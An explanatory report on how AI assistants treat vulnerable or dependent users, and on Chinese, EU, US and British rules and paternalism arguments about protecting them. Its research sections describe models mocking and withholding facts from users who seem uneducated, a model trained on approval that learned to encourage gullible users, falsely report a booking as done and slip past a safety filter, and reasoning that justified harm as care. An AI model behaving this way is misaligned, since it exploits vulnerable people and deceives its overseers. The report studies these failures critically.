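Some of the mockery may have been confused role play. The prompt contained only a biography followed by a question, and several replies seem to be written in the voice of the person in the biography. One begins "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words" and describes the speaker's own schooling as mostly reading, writing and arithmetic. But role play can't explain the replies in which Claude addresses Alexei by name or tells him that a question lies outside the "life experiences in your small village". The researchers also admit that the biographies they generated were caricatures,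 which may have exaggerated the effect.

The paper suggests several causes, though its experiment did not test any of them. The training text may contain prejudices against people who speak English as a second language. People who rate answers during training may prefer those that match their own mistaken beliefs, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem uneducated. Training may also discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. In one refusal, Claude told the user that it did not want to guess and possibly mislead them. If this explanation is right, an attempt to protect people led the model to withhold facts that it gave to others.

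### Newer evidence on language

The researchers presented the study at a major AI conference in January 2026, and MIT News' *Study* reported its findings. Neither added new data, so the findings still cover only the three old models.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied the related question of how the fluency of a user's English affects a model's answers. They rewrote real requests for writing help into more and less fluent English, producing 190,911 versions, and gave them to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weaknesses in vocabulary and rhetoric. Answer quality differed substantially between the most and least fluent requests.

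Zhou and colleagues changed how the request was written without telling the models anything about the user, and they measured writing quality rather than factual accuracy, so their study isn't a direct retest. A model may produce plainer prose because it is matching the user's style, and some users will want that. But others ask for help because their English is weak, and a reply that copies their limited vocabulary doesn't give them the help they asked for.

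The newer models in Kempermann's experiment gave safer advice when told that a user was poor, ill or isolated. This is consistent with the older results, because these facts can affect which advice is right. James's debts, for example, change what he should do with his inheritance. The older results involved facts such as Alexei's schooling, which has no bearing on the day of ovulation. An assistant could reasonably explain a notice period in simpler words to a tenant who writes in poor English, but it should give her the same number of days and the same advice to check the lease.

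### Two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained to win approval from simulated users can learn to manipulate the vulnerable ones.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to many simulated users, and another language model rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as such a user might. The researchers then adjusted the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

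In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who felt tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most of them approved of sound advice, but some approved when the therapist encouraged them to give in. The background notes suggested that the users who approved of encouragement were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, while the others could make up their own minds.

When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and continued to treat the rest properly. It learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not call them gullible, as long as something else in the notes set them apart.

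Training a model on user approval can reward it for identifying susceptible users. Suppose that two users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100 by giving each group what it approves of. The ratings don't penalise the harm this does to the two susceptible users.

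A model's average behaviour hides harm to a small group of users. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and the model harms only them, 98 per cent of its conversations look fine. A tester who checked 50 users at random would have a 36 per cent chance of missing all the susceptible ones. Standard tests are even less likely to find the problem, because their questions lack the personal details that set off the behaviour. The model with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

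### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would make a dangerous model look safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. When trained on approval alone, it learned to say the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter often missed this.

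Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a dependable check either. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but this result shows that a model can describe exploitation as care. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's explanation that it is treating someone differently to protect them.

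These experiments used only simulated users, who were designed to reward harmful replies. They show that this kind of training can teach a model to exploit a small group, but not that a company's product has done so. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on approval.

### Training on real users' approval

OpenAI trained its flattering April 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, but that update affected everyone. Meta ran a more controlled test with its own assistant, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained a model to predict which replies users would react to with a heart, then combined its predictions with helpfulness and safety scores to reward the assistant.

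Randomly chosen users received one of three versions of the assistant, with at least a million messages for each version. The version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version that put no weight on them, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and its safety score also fell. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

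Meta had chosen to train on hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. But people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training also taught the assistant to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent.

This confirms with real users that training on approval can change how an assistant behaves, especially in emotional conversations, and make it less helpful. But Han and colleagues did not report separate results for vulnerable users, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant treated them differently.

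*Who's in Charge?* found that, in real conversations, Claude was more likely to reply in ways that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions when the users seemed more vulnerable. Signs that the distortion had happened also became more common. This doesn't show that Claude was targeting vulnerable users. People in a crisis may ask for more validation and more detailed instructions. The same model also rated both how vulnerable the user was and how risky the conversation was, which could have created part of the link.

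The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited harmful agreement or control, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were harmful about as often as random picks would be. So its scores did not push Claude to exploit people, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, but they did not protect people from these harmful replies either.

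### Rewards, labels and tests

Williams's experiment gives the clearest evidence that how a model uses information about a user depends on the reward it was trained on. Before the training on approval, the Llama model behaved well with nearly all the therapy users, including the gullible ones. Afterwards, it used the same kind of information to harm them. The reasons for Claude's treatment of Alexei are much less certain.

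A company that labels overtrusting users to protect them could put them at greater risk if it also trains the assistant on their approval. Suppose it notes that a user accepts claims too easily, so that the assistant will express more doubt. The assistant could instead learn to use the note to identify where flattery is most likely to work. Many protective changes are also unpopular, as cognitive forcing was with people who enjoy thinking, so training on approval would tend to remove them, perhaps fastest for the users who dislike them most.

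Deleting the label would not solve this, since Williams's model could use other clues, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has many. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's memory could make unequal treatment worse. Those memories also contain the kind of personal facts that made arguments about investments more persuasive. It would be safer to reward accurate answers and sound advice instead of approval ratings, at least for emotional conversations and for users the company has flagged. The preference model's results show that a general aim such as "harmless" may not be specific enough.

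A company can test for unequal treatment by sending the same question with different users' details and comparing the answers. The facts in an answer about a notice period should be the same whether the tenant seems confident, lonely or easily persuaded. An answer about losing weight should change if the user has had anorexia, and someone has to judge whether the change is appropriate. The test must use the same memory and labels as the real product, because a model that behaves well without them may not behave well with them.

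It also has to report results separately for each group, because an average over all users could easily hide a violation of laws that forbid AI systems to exploit people's vulnerabilities. A few dozen questions per group would probably reveal a drop as large as Claude 3 Opus's, from 95 to 69 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 96 to 94 per cent, a company would need nearly 2,000 questions per group, or somewhat fewer if it compared the answers question by question.

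## What the law requires and forbids: China, the European Union and California

China requires companion services to look for signs of emotional dependence and respond to them. In the European Union, a company would probably need a user's explicit consent before looking for these signs, even if it only wanted to protect the user. California requires companies to watch for talk of suicide but not for dependence. These laws do little for users who trust an assistant's factual mistakes, such as a tenant who believes a wrong notice period.

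### China: a duty to respond to dependence

China's draft rules on human-like AI services went further on detecting dependence than the final rules. Article 11 of the draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

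The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The table compares the draft with the final text, using the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotions and dependence** | Assess both; intervene in extreme emotions or addiction | Identify safety risks promptly; respond on finding extreme emotions or signs of over-dependence |
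| **Suicide or self-harm** | A person takes over the chat; provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider offers help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| **Who must name a contact** | Minors and older people | All users |
| **Two hours of continuous use** | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| **Minors** | Companionship only with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; under-14s need consent for other companion services |
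| **Older people** | No imitations of their relatives; help with naming an emergency contact | Guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
| **Training on users' chats** | Only with separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| **Fines** | Only those in other laws | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The final rules dropped the express duty to assess every user's emotions and dependence, but Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn of over-dependence, which they can't do without detecting it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. The rules don't define dependence or limit how often a provider may wrongly flag someone.

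A provider that finds signs of dependence has to remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor quoted by Xinhua, suggests the wording "This is a machine, not a real person" for users who begin to confuse the two. The reminder probably won't help most dependent users, who already know they are talking to a machine. Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial knew they were talking to ChatGPT, but some still became dependent on it.

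No article requires a cooler tone. Article 8 comes closest by forbidding providers from pandering to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships are damaged. This rule protects users even if no detector has flagged them.

The duties are heavier in an emergency. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must reply in a calming way and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and alert the user's guardian or emergency contact. Adults therefore have to give the provider an emergency contact before they can use the service, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Contact is optional.

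Providers must also identify minors and move them to a restricted mode, with a way to appeal, much as ChatGPT's age prediction does. Guardians can get risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The draft rules would have stopped a company from offering an elderly widower an imitation of his son. The final rules drop this ban and encourage companies to develop companionship for older people. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. That would address the actual problem more directly, but a provider can learn a user's age from a form, while it usually has to infer mental state from what the user writes.

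### Which chatbots the Chinese rules cover

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft rules might cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants and education, unless these involve such interaction. So the rules don't cover a tenant's question about her lease, even if the answer costs her a month's rent.

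The boundary is harder to draw for an app that both answers factual questions and keeps people company. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing the characters that users had created in their general chatbots. Users attached to those characters lost them, much as ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o. The rules require providers to give notice before closing a service, but nothing more for users who will miss it.

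Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine at about $30,000, which is trivial for large companies. The authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would matter much more. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad. The full text of the rules requires the two-hour reminder for every user, although the firm's summary limits it to users who show signs of dependence.

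### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, forbids certain harmful uses of AI and leaves companies to decide how to avoid them. The relevant bans are in Article 5 and have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these bans in place. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

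Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" (quoted from RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*). The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Loneliness isn't among the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that a "specific" situation means something like extreme poverty, unemployment or migration status, not a feeling that anyone might have. Suppose that whenever a divorced woman tries to log off, an assistant tells her it will be lonely without her. However much this harms her, Article 5(1)(b) doesn't apply merely because she is lonely. It could apply if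 the user were 15, or if the assistant exploited a disability.

The Commission adds that Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness. This provision protects everyone but requires more proof. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

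Both bans have the same threshold of significant harm. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time and whether it is reversible. Feeling sad when a conversation ends almost certainly falls below the threshold, and a suicide attempt clearly meets it. The harm to a woman who has lost sleep and stopped seeing her sister falls between the two, and a regulator would have to examine her case individually.

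The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. In another of the Commission's examples, a provider means its wellbeing chatbot to keep users healthy, but the chatbot exploits their weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise. That rule matters for models like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned by itself to encourage gullible users' worst impulses. Gullibility isn't a listed vulnerability either, so a regulator would probably have to use Article 5(1)(a).

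Neither ban obliges a company to find out which users are dependent. The Commission recommends openness about what the system can do, user controls and measures against foreseeable harm, all of which a company can provide for every user. The bans also would not normally prevent a protective change of tone, because a slightly cooler reply is unlikely to cause significant harm.

A wrong answer about a notice period isn't manipulation, so these bans don't cover it. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The makers of these systems must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of the bias. A chatbot that answers a tenant's question is not normally high-risk.

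### Emotion in text and in the voice

The AI Act also has rules on emotion recognition, but they cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from *biometric data*, which means data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban therefore doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text.

If the divorced woman types that her flat feels empty, an assistant can infer that she is lonely without counting as an emotion recognition system. If she says it aloud and software infers her loneliness from the tremor in her voice, the rules for such systems apply. They would probably not apply to a system that transcribed her speech and made the inference from the words alone.

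Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere the practice is legal but counts as high-risk. The duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 50 requires telling people when a system is reading their emotions. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

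This is an odd distinction for chatbots, because a message can reveal far more about someone's dependence than tone of voice can. The classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic used in their studies analyzed conversations rather than faces.

### Is a note about dependence health data?

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the AI Act allows may still be illegal under other laws. The most important of these here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats scoring users for dependence as profiling. Profiling is often lawful, but Article 9 forbids companies from processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

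Article 4 defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. A diagnosis of depression obviously qualifies. It is less obvious that a program's guess about dependence does, but three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice help to answer the question:

- **Deduction (2022):** In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the court held that a partner's name can be sensitive data, because people can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.
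- **Errors (2023):** In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- **Probability (2024):** In *Lindenapotheke*, it held that an order for non-prescription medicine from a pharmacy is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else.

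None of these cases involved a chatbot. But if a company infers from a user's messages that she relies on its assistant so heavily that it harms her wellbeing, it has made a guess about her mental health. A flag recording that guess would very likely be health data, because under the three rulings it doesn't matter that the guess is deduced, only probable or possibly wrong. Renaming the flag "prefers neutral tone" wouldn't help if the company gives that label to people it believes are dependent.

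Less specific records are probably not health data. A record that someone used an assistant for three hours last night, or chose a warm style, reveals little about her health. The label "lonely" alone might or might not count, because loneliness isn't an illness. But a detector that can't tell harmful reliance from ordinary loneliness or long use would do little to protect people, so more useful labels are more likely to be health data.

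### What consent would involve

The exception most likely to fit is explicit consent. The company would have to ask something like, "May we check your chats for signs that you rely on the assistant too much, and make it less warm if we find them?" The user would have to actively agree, so a clause in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. She would also have to be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. If refusing meant losing access to the assistant, her consent probably wouldn't count as freely given.

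The check would then miss many of the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. If 40 per cent of users agreed to the check, and attached users were as willing as everyone else, it would miss 900 of those 1,500. Attached users may well be less willing, since they would be agreeing to a less warm companion.

The other exceptions are narrow. One allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it is unlikely to cover a woman who chats every night. Another allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only on the basis of an EU or national law. China's rules impose a duty of this kind on companion services, and Chinese data protection law generally lets companies process personal data without consent when a legal duty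 requires it.

Strictly, Article 9 also applies when a user tells an assistant about her depression and it replies. But the assistant can answer kindly without keeping a lasting record of her condition. Scoring her for dependence is a separate purpose, and consent to the use of her message for a reply doesn't cover it. A company could avoid this problem by training its assistant to respond well to what people write without scoring them.

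Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a user's account or messaging her brother might qualify, but adding a few hedges or using fewer emojis would hardly do so. A company that bases such decisions on health data needs the user's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it, and it must provide safeguards such as letting her contest the decision and have a person review it.

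A flagged user would also have the right to ask the company for a copy of its data about her, including the flag, and to ask the company to correct it. She could use these rights to find out why her assistant had changed.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, so the amendments to the AI Act didn't change this analysis.

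### California and New York: crises and reminders

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant could fall under it if people can use it as a companion.

If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. The operator must also have and publish a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. This requires the operator to detect such messages, but not to assess anyone's general state of mind.

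The operator must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI. It must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require break reminders for adults.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and must measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, which would have addressed dependence more directly.

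An operator in California may look for signs of dependence in its users. The state's privacy law treats health information as sensitive, but it generally lets people limit how companies use that information rather than requiring companies to get consent first. Most users never change their privacy settings, so a system that detects dependence would cover far more people in California than in the EU, including many who would have refused if asked.

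New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is more explicit about detection. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to crisis services. At least every three hours of continuing use, operators must also remind all users, including adults, that they aren't talking to a human. Like California's law, New York's doesn't require operators to detect emotional dependence.

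### What British gambling firms have to do

Britain already requires online gambling firms to monitor adults for a harm that builds up slowly. Under the Gambling Commission's code, they must watch each customer's spending, time and patterns of play, act on signs of harm, and check whether the action worked. When strong signs trigger an automatic response, a person must review the case, and the customer can contest the decision. Firms don't always comply. In 2023 businesses in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million for failings that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. There is better evidence that contacting gamblers can help. In *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, Jonsson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some of the heaviest losers at Norway's state gambling company to get a phone call about their losses, a letter or nothing. Over the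 next 12 weeks, their expected losses, given the bets they placed, fell by 29 per cent after a call, 15 per cent after a letter and 3 per cent with no contact. The trial didn't test the British rule, and British gamblers can more easily move to another firm. An AI company also has no measure of harm to a user's friendships comparable to a gambling company's exact record of a customer's losses.

### Duties compared

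The table lists what each law means for a provider that suspects an adult is emotionally dependent or in crisis, with the gambling code for comparison.

| | Must the provider detect it? | May the provider detect it? | What must it then do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China's companion rules** | Yes for safety risks; in effect yes for dependence | Yes, while protecting privacy | Dependence: remind the user that the content is from an AI. Danger to life or major financial loss: intervene and alert a contact |
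| **EU AI Act** | No | Yes from text; from voice or face, not at work or school except for medical or safety reasons | Nothing specific to dependence, but it must not manipulate or exploit people in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| **EU GDPR** | No | Very likely only with explicit consent, unless another law authorises it | Tell users, let them see and correct the data, and stop if they withdraw consent; offer human review of significant automated decisions |
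| **California's SB 243** | Only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Yes, but users can generally limit the use of health information | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| **New York's companion law** | Only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The law does not forbid it | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| **Britain's gambling code** | Yes, signs of gambling harm | Yes | Act in proportion to the signs, and check whether it worked |

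## Protect everyone, let users choose, or single some out: the arguments weighed

Outside China, the law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to look for emotionally dependent users and what to do about people who believe an assistant's mistakes. The arguments are easier to judge with one person in mind.

Peter is 62, and his wife died eight weeks ago. He talks to an AI assistant most nights, mainly about her. One night he asks about putting all of the £180,000 she left him into a property fund that a friend recommended. The assistant replies that the fund looks solid and that he can take his money out whenever he likes. The fund can suspend withdrawals for months, so if Peter invests because of that reply, he is over-relying on the assistant. It is harder to say whether he is emotionally dependent on it. The talks may be helping him through his grief, or they may be the reason he has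 stopped going to choir practice.

### Peter under three designs

A company could protect everyone in the same way by having its assistant tell anyone who asks about a property fund that such funds sometimes suspend withdrawals. Peter would get the warning even if the company knew nothing about his wife, and nobody could be wrongly flagged. But an experienced investor would have to read a sentence she didn't need.

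A bigger drawback of uniform rules is that they usually apply even to people who would be better off without them. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) uses airbags as an example. Some car buyers are better off paying for airbags and others would rather spend the money on a trip, but a legal requirement has to cover every sale or none, so it harms many people even if it helps many others. A warning does much less harm, because people who don't need it can ignore it.

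The same approach works less well for Peter's evening conversations. If the assistant suggested a counsellor to everyone who mentioned a death, he would soon tire of it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. A warning about property funds is useful to most people who ask about them, but people who mention a death may want very different things.

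If users choose their own settings, Peter can have a blunt assistant for money and a gentle one for the evenings. But a man who lost his wife eight weeks ago is unlikely to look through a settings menu, and he doesn't know he trusts the assistant too much about the fund. The company could ask him whether he wants it to slow him down on large financial decisions. If he says no, he may have thought it over or may just want to get rid of the question.

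An assistant that singles people out might infer from Peter's late hours and messages about his wife that he is vulnerable. It could then tell him that people often regret big financial decisions made soon after a death, and suggest leaving the money in a savings account for now. A good human adviser who knew about the funeral would probably say the same. The assistant could instead become less affectionate at night, which might lead him to return to the choir or just make his evenings worse.

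A *personalised default* combines the last two designs. The company guesses which settings would suit each person, starts them there and lets them change them. *Deciding by Default* (2013), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that this can avoid the bad fit of a single default without making everybody choose, but that it requires information about each person and can trap people in their past preferences. If the company predicts what Peter would pick, it will probably give him the warmest setting available. To give him the setting it predicts would be good for him instead, it needs a reason to put its own judgement ahead of his.

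### When an assistant may interfere

A soft paternalist would accept such a reason only if Peter's choice might be uninformed or involuntary, whereas a hard paternalist will sometimes interfere even with an informed, voluntary choice.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) is the best-known defence of the soft view. The philosopher Richard Arneson summarises it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg argues that the harm people do to themselves is always a good reason for a criminal ban if they did not choose it voluntarily enough, and never if they did. He requires a more voluntary choice when the risk is greater or the harm is harder to undo.

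Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and an assistant's caveat needs much less justification than a legal ban. But his standard still helps distinguish Peter's two activities.

Peter is about to invest under a false belief, like the man who steps onto a bridge without knowing it is damaged. The assistant should correct the mistake whatever else it does. Peter's grief may also be affecting his judgement, he is investing most of what he has, and he may not be able to get it back quickly. These are all reasons to ask him to wait. If he answers that he has read the documents, knows about the suspensions and wants the fund anyway, a soft paternalist has to let him go ahead.

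But soft paternalism gives the company hardly any grounds for making the assistant colder in Peter's evening conversations. He knows that he is talking to a machine, each conversation does little harm by itself, and he can stop tomorrow. The company would have stronger grounds if he kept trying to stop and couldn't, because his choice to carry on would then be less voluntary.

Asking a question is often enough to find out how well someone has thought through a choice. *Who's in Charge?* has one category for replies that direct users to their own values, such as "What matters most to you here?", and another for replies that leave the decision with them, such as "This is ultimately your decision to make". Such replies are good for someone deciding whether to sell the family home, but they can't replace telling Peter that the fund can freeze his money.

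A hard paternalist might have the assistant refuse to discuss the fund until Peter has seen a financial adviser. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein names Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes as defenders of *coercive paternalism*, which starts from the fact that people make many mistakes. Supporters of *nudges*, which steer people but leave them free to refuse, take a refusal more seriously because the person may have good reasons for it. Sunstein adds that even they might support a mandate if the evidence for it is very strong, as it may be for seatbelts.

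The evidence about Peter is far weaker. The assistant has only what he has typed to go on, and it has just given him a wrong answer about the fund, so it has a poor basis for overruling him. He could also put the same question to another company's assistant in a minute. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to leave or find a way around them, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. It recommends more attention to the responses in between.

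Recent writers disagree about where in that range AI assistants should be. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a firmly anti-paternalist principle. Under this principle, a model should assume that users are adults who can decide for themselves what is good for them, since they have to live with the results. It should point out risks they may have missed and then respect their choice. The principle is also against hedging that serves the model more than the user.

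*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should be *fiduciaries*, required to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee is. It argues that an assistant that builds a relationship with someone, advises on every part of their life and adapts to their psychology is unlike other tools. It also argues that a fiduciary can give guidance and still leave the decision to the user, because it is an adviser and not a moral authority. This is its reply to the worry that such an assistant would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy.

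Both approaches lead the assistant to explain the property fund's risk and let Peter decide. They would more likely differ over something he hasn't asked about. If his nightly conversations were clearly making his life worse, a fiduciary would have reason to raise the subject, even if that made him less likely to renew his subscription. An assistant that followed only the anti-paternalist principle might not mention it, because it might see no risk in what he had asked for.

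### Counting the people who don't need help

All of this concerns one man whose circumstances are known, but a company has to set a policy for millions of people, most of whom it will know much less about.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose a test for such policies. They call a measure *asymmetrically paternalistic* if it greatly helps people who are making a mistake and costs everyone else little or nothing. Let *p* be the share of people subject to the measure who are making the mistake, *B* the average benefit to each of them, and *C* the average cost to each of the others. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the measure does more good than harm if

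*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the ChatGPT example, one flag in eight was right, so *p* is 1/8 and the benefit to a correctly flagged user has to be more than seven times the harm to a wrongly flagged one. The table compares this with two measures that apply to everyone.

| Measure | Share of people subject to it who need it | How many times the cost the benefit must exceed |
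|---|---|---|
| **A caveat for everyone, where half of users over-rely** | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| **A change for users flagged as too attached** | 1 in 8 | 7 |
| **The same change for everyone, where 0.15 per cent are too attached** | 1 in 667 | 666 |

A caveat passes this test easily. Suppose it takes three seconds to read and saves one in 50 over-reliant users from a mistake that wastes an hour. The average benefit to over-reliant users is then 72 seconds, which is 24 times as long as a careful reader spends reading the caveat. If half of users over-rely, an assistant can therefore show the caveat to everyone and doesn't need to identify which users do.

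The argument for singling people out is strongest for emotional attachment, because it is rare. A measure with any real drawbacks is hard to justify if 666 people have to put up with it for every one who needs it. Detection reduces that number to seven. But some measures have almost no drawbacks for other users, such as training the assistant not to beg people to stay when they say goodnight, and a company can apply those to everyone.

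The figure of seven also makes detection look better than it is, for two reasons. First, *B* is an average over everyone who is rightly flagged, including those the measure doesn't help. If a cooler tone helped only one in ten of them and did nothing for the rest, each person helped would have to gain more than 70 times what a wrongly flagged user loses. Second, the experiments on warmth didn't test a change of tone partway through, so nobody knows whether it would help even one in ten. If it hurts more than it helps, *B* is negative, and even a perfect detector would do net harm.

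The other missing cost is that of being assessed. In the example, the detector has to examine a million people to flag 1,425 correctly, which is about 700 assessments for each right flag. If each assessment costs the person *M* in lost privacy, the condition becomes roughly

*B* > 7*C* + 700*M*.

Suppose people mind being scored only a hundredth as much as they would mind having their assistant wrongly changed. The second term is then also 7*C*, so the benefit has to be 14*C*. People who don't mind being scored add nothing to this term, so a company can keep it small by asking permission first.

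Whether people can refuse a protection also matters. Camerer and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods, and one might suit Peter. A compulsory two-week wait would cost a well-informed investor with £180,000 about £200, if the fund earned three percentage points a year more than a savings account. A suggestion to wait would take up only a few seconds of that investor's time, but it would do less for someone who wrongly ignored it.

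A measure can pass this test and still be unfair, because the test adds up gains and losses across different people. Seven users might get a worse assistant so that an eighth gets a better one. Under soft paternalism, a company may interrupt the seven for long enough to find out that they are fine, but must end the change for them once they have said so, however large the benefit to the eighth.

### Objections to singling people out

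If Peter's assistant became less warm without telling him, he might wonder what he had said wrong. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. By that standard, secretly changing the assistant's tone to loosen his attachment looks manipulative, even if the motive is kind.

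A defender could reply that an assistant has to have some tone and that nobody calls a plain default manipulative. That is true, but a default isn't based on a guess about Peter's weaknesses. One test is whether the measure would still work if he knew about it. A warning that the fund can freeze his money works just as well when he knows why he is getting it. If a cooler tone works only while he doesn't notice it, the company is relying on his ignorance.

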